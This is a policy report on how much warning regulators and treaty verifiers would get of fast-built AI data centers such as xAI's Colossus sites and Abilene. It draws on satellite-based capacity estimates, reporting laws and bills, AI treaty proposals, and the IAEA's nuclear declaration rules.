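Epoch AI hasn't found errors that large in its checks so far. In the two cases where it obtained the actual cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, it could only compare the model's results with indirect estimates, such as those based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77 and 118 percent of those estimates. But Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same data, so these checks probably make it look more accurate than it would be on a new site.

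A factor of 1.4 covers the error in 80 percent of Epoch AI's estimates of IT power, so an estimate of 100 MW means a range of 71 to 140 MW. An authority with a 100 MW threshold couldn't tell from that estimate alone whether its rule applied to the site. It could be much more confident that the rule applied to a site estimated at 300 MW, because the site would still have 150 MW if the estimate were twice the true figure.

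Misidentifying the equipment can cause a bigger error. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers. Standard Amazon data centers are also difficult to assess with the model because they have no obvious fans outside, even though one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips.

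Even a correct figure gives the maximum power a site can draw, which is usually more than it uses. Satellite images also don't show who is renting the computers, or whether the computers are training a model or answering users' questions.

In late 2024, the AI computing researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz made a similar criticism. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they considered satellite images of limited use because the number, type and power consumption of chips are hard to determine from them. Epoch AI has since partly answered this objection by using cooling equipment to produce usable estimates of power. But estimates of the chips still depend mainly on company disclosures and sales data.

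### Musk's gigawatt claim

On January 17, 2026, Elon Musk wrote that Colossus 2 was operational and called it the "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world," a claim that outsiders could check. The next day, Komersant's *Musk’s company is the first in the world* reported the claim as fact.

On January 19, Epoch AI disputed the claim that xAI's Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt. Its post, reproduced in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026), agreed that the data center was running but said the site lacked the cooling to run 550,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May. 3DTested's account of the analysis also gives a figure of 350 MW for the site's cooling, which does not appear in the text of the post.

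The images support Epoch AI's conclusion. On January 13, four days before Musk's post, one large array of outdoor coolers looked almost complete and two more appeared to be under construction. Epoch AI's timeline lists 239 MW of IT power at the site on that date, less than the cooling could support, because only the first cluster was running.

The gap is too large for the known errors to explain. In the first cluster, 110,000 chips needed 239 MW of IT power, so 550,000 similar chips would need about 1,200 MW. Cooling of 350 MW would cover less than a third of that. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated the cooling by half, the site could have removed only 700 MW of heat. That is just short of what a one-gigawatt data center would need, since one gigawatt of facility power with an overhead factor of 1.4 leaves about 714 MW of IT power.

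SpaceX's filing supports the same conclusion without relying on a count of coolers. Even the first two clusters together would have needed at most about 740 MW of facility power. Musk may have been describing the planned site or the number of chips xAI had bought, but the cluster running in January was far below a gigawatt.

Colossus 2 crossed one gigawatt of facility power 79 to 149 days after Musk's post, a range that includes Epoch AI's May forecast.

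Images were useful in this case because the claim was wrong by a wide margin. They would have been much less useful for deciding whether a site had 950 MW or 1,050 MW.

### Comparing announcements with images in Ajman

A Federation of American Scientists report compares a company's announcements with the construction stage visible in images from nearby dates, rather than using images to estimate computing capacity. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's data center project, so the two groups aren't entirely independent, but this method doesn't rely on the cooling model.

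Its main case is a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna planned with 20 halls of 5 MW each.

| Date | Visible in images | Khazna's announcements |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2024 | Two fenced construction yards, storage units | None yet |
| October 14–15, 2024 | Site outline and disturbed ground | Construction has begun; operation by the third quarter of 2025 |
| April 2025 | Foundations incomplete on April 3 | Steel structures complete, on April 21; first phase due in December 2026 |
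| August 22, 2025 | Steel nearing completion, eastern end still exposed | None cited |
| November 13, 2025 | Roof well advanced | None cited |

The October announcement matched the images, but the April one almost certainly didn't, because crews would have had to finish the foundations and put up all the steel in 18 days. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures," but if it meant the building's frame, the April announcement was at least four months early.

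The April announcement also delayed the site's opening by more than a year. An authority that relied on the original date would have expected a running data center in September 2025, when the building didn't yet have a finished roof. The delay gave the authority more time here, but a company could also open a site earlier than announced.

The Ajman yards were visible in satellite images from May 2024, more than five months before the announcement, but nothing about them identified a future data center. According to the report, ordinary satellite images are therefore better for following known sites than for finding new ones. Epoch AI's discovery in Madison County fits this view, since it began with a newspaper article that narrowed the search to one county.

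### How fast methods change the signs

The methods that shorten construction also change what outsiders can see. Some signs disappear, while others become more important.

| Method | Signs that disappear or weaken | Signs that remain | Signs that appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reused building | Land clearing, foundations, steel, roof | Purchase, outdoor cooling, power equipment, heat | New utility connections |
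| On-site generation | Grid application | All building work, cooling, heat | Turbines, gas supply, air permits |
| Prefabricated units | Some of the work on site | Land clearing, roof, cooling, power equipment | Deliveries of large modules |
| Tents | Long construction of walls and roof | Land clearing, cooling, power equipment | A distinctive building shape |

Satellite images show a project's scale least clearly when it reuses an existing building. At Colossus 1 the first visible work was a new road, and at Colossus 2 crews cleared land beside the warehouse. Neither sign shows the scale of the project as clearly as ten new building shells would. The main evidence at Colossus 2 was the cooling equipment that crews installed outside about two months before the first cluster ran.

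Companies that generate power on site sometimes still apply for grid power. xAI did so at both Memphis sites, and the requests revealed its plans, but their dates no longer indicated when the sites could open.

Turbines are easier to identify than most equipment because they stand in rows and have round exhaust stacks, air filters and large intake structures. Aerial photographs revealed 35 turbines at Colossus 1, and a later satellite image, from October 19, 2025, showed that 12 remained, which was within the county permit's limit.

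Air permits revealed less about Colossus 2, because Mississippi had exempted the temporary turbines in Southaven. Observers also had to connect that power plant with a data center across the state line. Property records, the power lines and the batteries beside the warehouse helped them do this.

Substations provide a weaker check on capacity. The Federation of American Scientists noticed that a new substation at Colossus 1 was about the same size as one rated at 150 MW, and inferred a similar capacity. That matched the 150 MW the utility had planned to supply through it. But reported deliveries to the site later stayed far below what its substations could carry.

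Construction with tents and prefabricated units still produces most of the same signs, but their timing is less predictable. Meta's northern tents in Ohio had roofs long before they had power, but at a site that already has power, the roofs could be the last major sign before the computers start.

### How much of the world the data cover

Epoch AI's coverage has grown. In November 2025, its data covered 13 sites and about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*. By September 2026, Epoch AI put the figures at 86 sites and 44 percent. It estimates a share of 45 percent for November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. The interval is wide partly because Epoch AI must also estimate the world total, which it does from chip sales.

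The missing 55 percent includes chips in older and smaller data centers, as well as in any large ones Epoch AI hasn't found. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, and many sites below 100 MW could together hold a significant share of the chips. Its coverage of new sites above 100 MW is probably higher than 45 percent, at least in the United States, but Epoch AI gives no separate figure. It includes future sites only once construction has started, so its data rarely extend more than two or three years ahead.

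Coverage of China is thinner. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses chip counts to estimate the country's total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with large uncertainty. Horinger has an estimated 81,000. Another site in Inner Mongolia has 123,000, according to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab*. It lists ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, only as a possible user. Together the two sites would account for about 7 percent of ChinaTalk's total, though Epoch AI tracks other Chinese sites too.

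Horinger shows that the method can still work there. Three buildings with heavy cooling were running by August 18, 2026, with an estimated 170 MW of IT power. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch AI estimated 286 MW for four such buildings, including one that wasn't yet running. It says Epoch AI compared this estimate with a 304 MW substation and 230 MW of backup generators. The three figures are close enough to rule out a gigawatt site, but not to determine the site's exact size.

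At Horinger, a local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing around September 23, 2026. Epoch AI allowed another three months for installing servers, so it expects the building to start operating in late December.

It is harder to determine which chips a data center uses than how much power it has. Horinger has 18 percent of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in June, but its estimated computing capacity is only 7 percent of Colossus 2's because Epoch AI assumes that Horinger uses less efficient Huawei chips. With the same chips as Colossus 2, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000. A rule based on computing capacity would therefore need evidence about the chips as well as images of the building.

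A large building may also be partly empty. Tom's Hardware argues that China can build a one-gigawatt shell much faster than it can make enough chips to fill it. For Horinger's next building, Epoch AI counts only 76 percent of the reported capacity of 100,000 accelerators, because 76 percent of the racks in the surrounding district are reportedly occupied.

For some Chinese projects, the public evidence still comes mainly from unnamed sources. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site under construction in Inner Mongolia, reportedly for answering users rather than for training. Images could eventually confirm the buildings and the cooling, but not how DeepSeek intends to use the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that another Chinese company, Z.ai, has started a one-gigawatt data center built entirely on Chinese chips.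 Its source didn't disclose the location, so outsiders can't yet check the claim against the cooling equipment there.

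## Rules that require notice before a facility operates

An authority that relies on satellite images and public records has to work out what a company is building. A law that makes the company declare the site removes much of that work, but how much warning the authority gets depends on when the company must declare it. The European Union requires this after a data center is running, while Texas requires it when the developer asks for grid power. The United States came closest to a general requirement for advance notice in 2024, with a proposal that never took effect.

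### The 2023 executive order

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, issued on October 30, 2023 and printed in the Federal Register (2023), told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who would "acquire, develop, or possess" a large computing cluster. The reports were to cover the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted as large if its machines were in a single data center, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

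The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to impose the reporting requirement, but didn't say how long before or after opening a cluster a company had to report it. A company that was still installing chips was arguably "developing" a cluster and had to report it, but it could also have argued that it had nothing to report until the cluster could reach the threshold.

On January 26, 2024, the department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had already identified as developing powerful AI models or planning to, so the survey was a poor way to discover unknown builders. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as "now defunct" in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

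### Six months' notice, four times a year

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have reported every quarter, on January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15. Each report would have had to include any cluster above the threshold that the company planned to acquire or develop in the next six months.

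A company that planned well ahead would have given between three and six months' notice. If it planned to acquire a cluster on October 15, it had to report the plan on April 15, but if it planned to do so on October 16, it could wait until the July 15 report. The notice could be longer if "developing" a cluster included constructing it, because the six months would then count back from the start of the work.

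The bureau would have responded to each report with questions, and the company would have had 30 days to reply, 14 days to correct an incomplete reply, and 7 days to answer any further questions. A company that had nothing more to report would still have had to confirm this for seven quarters. The bureau expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies at first and to take them a total of 5,000 hours a year.

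The questions had to cover training plans, the ownership and security of models, and safety test results. The bureau could have added questions about the cluster's power supply or opening date, but the proposal didn't require them. The proposal also gave the bureau no power to delay a cluster while studying the answers. The Defense Production Act, on which the proposal relied, lets the government inspect premises, but the proposed rule didn't provide for inspections.

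A company could also have stayed below the threshold by changing its network. The proposal dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center, but it counted only machines connected by links faster than 300 gigabits per second. Two groups of 40,000 H100s in the same building, joined by slower links, would have counted as two clusters, each below the threshold under the most likely way of counting. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* still listed the proposal as unfinished in November 2024, two months before Trump revoked the order it was based on.

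### When Colossus 1 would have crossed the threshold

The number of chips needed to reach 10^20 operations per second depends on how the operations are counted. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, which are more precise. DatacenterDynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out that the 2023 order didn't specify which precision to use. The 2024 proposal didn't either, but it excluded "sparsity", a method of skipping zeros that doubles a chip's advertised speed.

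Epoch AI lists Colossus 1 at 5.46 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second from 276,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.98 × 10^15 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, about 50,500 H100s reach the threshold.

| Way of counting | Operations per second for one H100 | H100s needed | When Colossus 1 crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, without sparsity | 0.99 × 10^15 | about 101,000 | About September 2, 2024, or later |
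| 8-bit, without sparsity | 1.98 × 10^15 | about 50,500 | Between August 11 and September 2, 2024 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3.96 × 10^15 | about 25,300 | About August 11, 2024 |

The choice of precision might have determined whether the rule covered xAI's 100,000 H100s, the largest AI cluster of its time. At 16 bits, they came to 98.9 percent of the threshold, so the rule might not have applied until xAI expanded the cluster. Epoch AI's chip counts are rounded, so a gap of about 1 percent is too small to be sure the cluster fell below the threshold.

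At 8-bit precision, the cluster crossed the threshold while xAI was still installing it. The table shows when the first report would have been due if the 2024 proposal had been in force that year.

| xAI's position | First report due | Compared with the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Already planned the cluster by April 15 | April 15, 2024 | 118 to 140 days before |
| Settled its plan between April 16 and July 15 | July 15, 2024 | 27 to 49 days before |
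| Treated the cluster as reportable only once it existed | October 15, 2024 | 43 to 65 days after |

xAI probably had a plan by April 15, since work on the site began nine days later. But a company can say that it hasn't made a final decision, and an outsider would find that hard to disprove. A July report would have come after the public announcement of the project in June. If the bureau had sent its questions the same day, xAI could have answered as late as August 14, when the cluster may already have been over the threshold.

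The bureau published its proposal on September 11, nine days after Musk announced that Colossus 1 was online. The executive order was in force throughout the project, but it isn't publicly known whether xAI reported the cluster under the order. The bureau treats the answers it collects as confidential.

A fixed computing threshold also covers smaller sites as chips improve. At Colossus 1's ratio of power to computing capacity, 50,500 H100s use about 70 MW of IT power. About 20,000 of the newer chips in the first Colossus 2 cluster provide the same capacity using about 43 MW. A smaller site needs fewer generators and may fit into an existing building, so it can be ready sooner. The order required the Commerce Department to update the threshold regularly. Raising it would restrict the rule to larger sites again, but would also exempt some clusters that the old threshold covered.

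### Laws in force in Europe and Texas

The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a 2024 regulation adopted under it require operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power to report every year. The reports cover installed IT power, energy and water use, and other figures for the previous calendar year. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May 15.

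These reports come after a data center starts operating. If one opens in December 2026, its 2026 figures are due by May 15, 2027, about five months later. If it opens on January 1, 2027, its first full set of figures is due in May 2028, more than 16 months later. Colossus 2 went from its first cluster to a gigawatt of facility power in less time than that.

The European data is still useful because the reporting threshold is low. It is a small fraction of the size of any site in this field, so a company can't easily avoid reporting by splitting a project into several buildings. The duty to report depends on the computers' power demand, not on where the electricity comes from, so it also covers a site with its own gas turbines. Data centers used only for defense or civil protection are exempt.

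Texas's Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, applies earlier in a project, when a customer asks to connect at least 75 MW of new demand to the grid. The state's utility commission can set a lower threshold. The customer has to pay at least $100,000 for an initial study, show that it controls the site, and disclose its backup generators and any similar request it has made elsewhere in Texas. The last disclosure makes duplicate, or "phantom", requests easier to spot.

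For a developer that depends on the grid, these disclosures come before operation, often by years. The notice is long only because the connection takes a long time, since the law doesn't set a number of days between disclosure and opening. A data center with its own power plant and no grid connection doesn't have to make the connection request, and one that connects later may make it after the computers are running. Such a rule would largely not have covered Colossus 2 until it connected to the grid, although xAI discussed its needs with the local utility much earlier.

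The European Union's law is meant to measure and reduce energy use, while the Texas law is meant to protect the grid and keep other customers from paying for unnecessary lines. Neither law requires regulators to ask what a site's chips will be used for.

### Two bills in Congress

Virginia congressman Eugene Vindman introduced the Data Center Oversight Act in late October 2026. The bill would require the US Energy Information Administration to collect and publish information about existing and proposed data centers, according to *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026). Companies would have to disclose who owns each site, how much energy and water it uses, and whether they have signed nondisclosure agreements with public officials.

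Because the bill includes proposed sites, it could give notice before construction begins. The amount of notice would depend on how often the agency collects the information and when it considers a project "proposed".

A company that fails to report, or reports misleading information, could be fined up to $1 million a day. On Cleanview's revenue estimate, that is about a third of the daily revenue of a data center with 100 MW of IT power. For a site the size Colossus 2 had reached by June, it would be 3 to 4 percent, so the fine would put the least pressure on the largest sites.

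The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would require reports after a data center opens. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a requirement that AI data centers above 50 MW, including connected buildings that together exceed 50 MW, report yearly to the Environmental Protection Agency. A 2024 version would have made reporting voluntary. Under the new bill, the agency could fine an operator only if a report was still missing six months after it was due. A site that opened just after one year's deadline could therefore run for about 18 months before its operator could be fined.

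Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their supporters would then have to reintroduce them. The table compares them with the earlier rules.

| Rule | Status | Size covered | When the authority learns of a site | Applies off the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Revoked | 10^20 operations per second | No deadline | Yes |
| 2024 Commerce proposal | Never finalized | Above 10^20 operations per second | Usually 3 to 6 months before a planned acquisition | Yes |
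| EU energy reporting | In force | 500 kilowatts of IT power | About 5 to 16 months after opening | Yes |
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | In force | 75 MW of grid demand | When the developer requests a connection | No |
| Data Center Oversight Act | Bill | Existing and proposed data centers | Depends on the agency's schedule | Apparently |
| AI Environmental Impacts Act | Bill | Above 50 MW | In a yearly report | Yes |

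### Declarations and inspections under a treaty

Proposals for international agreements on AI rely less on construction time than one might expect from these rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, starts with declarations in which companies and other organizations would state which large computing clusters they own and what they use them for.

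A verifier, either another government or an international body, would then check the declarations in four ways:

- The declared work is what the chips actually did.
- The declared work follows the agreed rules.
- The known clusters aren't doing any other large-scale work.
- Nobody is running a large cluster in secret.

Baker and colleagues consider six kinds of evidence for each of these checks: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images as a supplement because images are less reliable. Whistleblowing and interviews could begin with little preparation, but the technical methods still need considerable research.

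Under this system, the verifier can start work after the data center opens. Sensors and traffic readers could be added to chips already installed, although some insecure chips might need replacing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of advanced chips running for several months. If a prohibited training run takes that long, the verifier has those months to find it, even if the data center was built without warning. Those months would be of little help in enforcing a limit on the size of the data center itself, because the operator would break that rule on the first day.

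The design checks apply to the chips, so a country could pass them without submitting plans for a data center. Inspectors might scan a chip and compare its physical layout with its published design to make sure nobody had added a hidden way around the security features.

Declaring a site is also less sensitive than declaring what runs on it, which could expose a company's models and training methods. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use a list of data centers to choose military targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk.

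Scher and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose that inspectors count existing chips and then track new ones from the factory to a monitored site. Future chips might confirm their location by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since the response time limits how far the chip can be from each server. But a thief who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location.

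Once inspectors know where the chips are, the operator can account for their time. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can verify work that used 7 million chip-hours, the remaining 200,000 equal about 280 chips running all month. That would be too few for a large hidden training run at this site, but a violator could combine unexplained time from many sites.

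Chip tracking could work even if construction took no time, because the warning would begin when the chips left the factory. But the records would need to show where the chips went, not just who ordered them. Musk reportedly had Nvidia redirect H100s reserved for Tesla to xAI and X, his social media company. A registry based on the original orders would have wrongly listed Tesla as the owner.

In 2025, Scher and other researchers at the institute published a draft treaty that would cover any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. That is less than a tenth of the computing power of one rack of 72 newer chips at Colossus 2. A small office or an ordinary server room could hold a cluster that size, so construction time is irrelevant. But inspectors would have to deal with a very large number of sites, many of them unable to train a leading model on their own.

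### How the nuclear notice rule changed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has dealt with the same question about notice for nuclear facilities since the 1970s. Countries that accept its full inspections must send it design information about new facilities. Inspectors use the plans to work out how nuclear material will move through a plant and where to put cameras and seals. They also visit during construction to check that the building matches the plans.

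Under a 1976 provision called Code 3.1, countries normally had to send this information at least 180 days before a new facility was due to first receive nuclear material. This deadline gave inspectors time to prepare, and an empty plant can't produce material for a bomb. But a country could legally spend years building a uranium enrichment plant and tell the IAEA only six months before nuclear material was due to arrive.

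After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret nuclear program in Iraq, including unfinished enrichment facilities. In February 1992, the IAEA's governing board decided that countries must give notice of new nuclear facilities earlier. A country now has to send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorizes construction. It must send fuller plans at least 180 days before construction starts, and a description of the finished plant at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives.

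Requiring earlier notice gives inspectors more time. It also makes an undeclared enrichment plant a violation while it is still being built. Under the old rule, a half-built plant could be legal even if it was undeclared, and other countries had to argue about what its owner intended.

Each country had to accept the change separately, and Iran was slow to do so. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran argued that it didn't yet have to declare the plant, because it was still bound only by the 180-day rule. It accepted the new version in February 2003. In March 2007, it announced that it was returning to the old version, but the IAEA replied that a country couldn't change the arrangement on its own.

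The disagreement became important in September 2009, when Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, built into a mountain at Fordow. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been following it. Iran said it had decided in the second half of 2007 to build the plant and had declared it earlier than necessary, but on the IAEA's reading of the rules, the declaration was about two years late.

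Enrichment at Fordow began around the end of 2011, so the IAEA had a little over two years to prepare. Under its own reading of the rule, Iran could have waited until mid-2011 to declare the site. Iran agreed to follow the 1992 version again as part of the 2015 nuclear deal, then stopped in February 2021. The rule gave the IAEA a clear basis for objecting, but in both Iranian cases others had found the site before Iran declared it.

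### Where the nuclear comparison fails

The old 180-day period was short compared with the years it takes to build an enrichment plant, but it is long compared with the time the fastest data center projects take. If xAI had been required to declare Colossus 1 at least 180 days before it crossed the 10^20 threshold, the declaration would have been due between February 13 and March 6, 2024, seven to ten weeks before work on the site began.

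The 1992 trigger also depends on a decision to construct a facility. xAI moved into an old factory, and Meta refilled data centers it already owned. A company in Meta's position could truthfully say it never decided to construct anything. For such projects, the decision to install the chips would be a closer equivalent. But a company can make that decision later, and it leaves less evidence outside the company than a construction contract does.

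The arrival of nuclear material is also a clearer event than the arrival of chips. Nuclear material is dangerous in fairly small amounts and has few legitimate users, so the IAEA can keep accounts of it almost everywhere. Companies buy AI chips for many ordinary purposes, and a site can cross a threshold halfway through a delivery. The chip supply chain does help regulators, because few factories make advanced chips.

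Finally, the IAEA deals with governments, which normally know about civilian nuclear plants because they have to license them. A government may have no comparable record of a private data center that generates its own power in a converted warehouse. A treaty would therefore need domestic laws requiring companies to declare such sites to their government, so that the government could declare them to an international body.

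## How much warning fast construction leaves

A deadline for declaring a data center helps only if it leaves the authority enough time to respond. That time is shorter than the construction period, because the authority first has to learn of the project, check what it is and decide what to do:

Usable warning = date of regulated operation − date of the first actionable sign − time needed to verify and decide

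The warning window is the time between the first actionable sign and the date of regulated operation. The first actionable sign is the earliest evidence that gives an authority a place or company to investigate and a legal reason to do so. The date of regulated operation is the day the site first runs at the size the rule applies to. The warning window covers everything from noticing the sign to issuing a decision, including requests for documents, site visits and internal approval.

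If the result is negative, the site is already running when the authority decides. A result of zero is little better, because decisions take time to have an effect. Inspectors have to travel, and a company can challenge an order in court.

There is no established figure for the response time, so the calculations below use assumed values of 30, 90 and 180 days. Thirty days might be enough for a national regulator with trained staff and clear powers. Ninety days would allow time for written questions and a disputed answer, and 180 days would allow time for several governments to agree on the evidence.

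In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that locating large data centers could take days or weeks, so 30 days is plausible for the checking alone. But decisions can take much longer. A federal judge took six and a half months just to allow the lawsuit over xAI's turbines to proceed.

### Results for Colossus 1, Colossus 2 and Abilene

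A rule that applied from 100 MW of IT power would have covered Colossus 1 by September 2, 2024, Abilene by September 26, 2025, and Colossus 2 by October 19, 2025. The date of the first site work is known for all three, but the first public sign of each project is harder to date.

The first public warning of Colossus 1 was probably its announcement on June 5, 2024, 42 days after work on a new road began. The Greater Memphis Chamber's *Velocity Meets Potency* (2024) still described the project as awaiting approval from the Tennessee Valley Authority and local agencies.

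The Greater Memphis Chamber later announced that xAI had bought a one-million-square-foot property in southwest Memphis, which became Colossus 2. SemiAnalysis dates the purchase to March 7, 2025, a week after the land clearing began. The table uses March 7, although the announcement may have come slightly later.

For Abilene, the table starts the public warning period on January 21, 2025, when OpenAI announced Stargate and said construction had begun in Texas. The actual warning was probably longer, because Epoch AI lists an air permit application for the first two buildings among its sources, and such applications normally come before construction.

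| Site and start of the count | Warning window (days) | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, site work (April 24, 2024) | 131 | 101 | 41 | −49 |
| Colossus 1, announcement (June 5, 2024) | 89 | 59 | −1 | −91 |
| Colossus 2, site work (February 28, 2025) | 233 | 203 | 143 | 53 |
| Colossus 2, purchase (March 7, 2025) | 226 | 196 | 136 | 46 |
| Abilene, site work (May 31, 2024) | 483 | 453 | 393 | 303 |
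| Abilene, Stargate announcement (January 21, 2025) | 248 | 218 | 158 | 68 |

Usable warning is negative only at Colossus 1. An authority that needed 180 days would have been too late by either count of the warning time, and one that needed 90 days would have been a day late if it started from the announcement. The site may have reached 100 MW up to three weeks before September 2, in which case the authority that needed 90 days could have been more than 20 days late.

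Counting from the first site work gives the 90-day authority 41 days, but that assumes the authority recognized the project from a new road beside an empty factory. Counting from the announcement is more realistic for Colossus 1, unless someone involved told the authority earlier.

At Colossus 2, even a 180-day response would have left about seven weeks. An earlier public sign came on December 4, 2024, when the Greater Memphis Chamber's *xAI Memphis Announces Expansion Of Supercomputer with Addition Of Tech Companies* (2024) disclosed plans to expand Colossus to more than a million chips. That was 319 days before the first Colossus 2 cluster ran, so a 180-day response would have left 139 days. But the release described an expansion of the existing facility, so an authority that relied on satellite images wouldn't have known where to look. One that could question xAI directly might have learned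 about the second site.

A higher threshold gives the authority more warning, but only by leaving large amounts of computing capacity unregulated. Colossus 2 reached one gigawatt of facility power 402 to 472 days after the first site work, which leaves 222 to 292 days after a 180-day response. Abilene took an estimated 832 to 884 days, which leaves 652 to 704. But a one-gigawatt rule would never have applied to Colossus 1, and Colossus 2 had about 556,000 H100-equivalents before it reached that threshold.

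### Expanding a site that is already running

The results above are for new sites. Operators can expand existing sites much faster because the land, the workforce and much of the power supply are already there. Epoch AI estimated the IT power of Colossus 2 at 490 MW on April 6, 2026, and 946 MW on June 15, 70 days later. Computing capacity doubled over the same period, and the increase was more than five times the size of the first cluster at Colossus 1.

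The expansion took longer than 70 days to build. A second array of coolers was already about half complete on April 6, and two arrays had been under construction on January 13. An authority that recognized the January work as the start of the expansion would have had up to 153 days of warning.

When a known site expands, the authority doesn't have to find it or identify the owner. But the expansion is easier to miss, because more coolers at a site with hundreds of them attract less attention than a new building. Some of the new coolers may also be replacements. At Colossus 1, xAI removed all its air-cooled chillers after adding cooling towers, so counting only the new equipment would have overstated the growth.

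### Changing who uses the chips

Computing capacity can also pass to another company without any construction. On May 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic had planned for its revenue and usage to grow tenfold a year, but in the first quarter they were growing at a rate of 80-fold, and the company didn't have enough chips to keep up.

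Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would have access to more than 300 MW and 220,000 chips "within the month". Epoch AI therefore assumes that Anthropic was using the site by June 1, 26 days after the announcement. A satellite image from June 15 showed no major changes since February, apart from some solar panels next to the building. xAI had taken 454 days from the first site work to build the same capacity.

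| Change and first sign | Warning window (days) | After 30 days | After 90 days | After 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 expansion, coolers under construction (January 13, 2026) | Up to 153 | 123 | 63 | −27 |
| Colossus 2 expansion, second array half complete (April 6, 2026) | Up to 70 | 40 | −20 | −110 |
| Anthropic's use of Colossus 1, announcement (May 6, 2026) | About 26 | −4 | −64 | −154 |

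The change of user would matter a great deal under a rule about which companies may train large models or how much capacity each may control. It wouldn't matter under a rule that only limits the size of a site, because Colossus 1 stayed the same size. Anthropic said it would use the chips to serve its paying subscribers, so the 26 days show how fast one company can take over another's chips, but not that Anthropic started a training run.

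This transfer was easy to notice because Anthropic announced it. A confidential lease might leave no public record, and a company that switches its own chips from answering users to training a model doesn't need a lease.

### The case that the warning window has shrunk

A conventional developer that waits four years for a grid connection gives the utility about 1,460 days' notice. A response that took 180 days would leave almost 1,300 days. The public had 89 days' notice of Colossus 1 and 226 days' notice of Colossus 2, not counting the December announcement. On-site generation accounts for most of the difference.

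The size at which a data center becomes a concern may also be falling. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of AI capability to about a third each year. If that continued and training time stayed the same, matching a model trained on 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 33,000 a year later and 11,000 the year after that. A rule meant to cover the same capability would have to include smaller clusters, which companies can finish sooner. Colossus 1 had 25,000 H100-equivalents on August 11, 2024, 67 days after its public announcement, so a response that took 90 days from the announcement would have been 23 days late.

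Secret projects could give even less warning. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers ways to hide a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents and concludes that an ordinary industrial building would be easier to use than an underwater site or a mine. Equipment could arrive in normal shipments, workers could come and go without attracting attention, and there would be little visible construction. Such a site might be easier to detect once it was running, but that would be too late for advance warning.

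Scher and colleagues raise a related concern about "breakout", in which a country openly abandons an agreement and tries to build a dangerous AI system before others can stop it. They worry that this could happen quickly because the chips already exist. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, they think rebuilding might take a decade or more. Their draft treaty instead keeps the chips so that people can keep using today's AI systems, and it relies on monitoring and enforcement.

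Epoch AI expects lead times to grow with the size of a project, so the largest future sites may take longer to build. Smaller sites, expansions and existing chips may still leave less warning.

### Can other builders match xAI's speed?

xAI had advantages that most builders lack. It found large empty buildings, obtained mobile turbines and, at Colossus 1, reportedly received some chips that Nvidia had reserved for Tesla. Turbine manufacturers have since sold much of their future production, and few empty factories have enough land, gas and water. It would be a mistake to treat 122 days as the new normal for construction.

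But these shortages mainly limit how many companies can build this fast. They don't slow down a company that already has what it needs. A developer could spend two years buying a warehouse, turbines and chips before starting any site work, then put them together in a few months. An authority that watched only construction would miss the two years of purchases.

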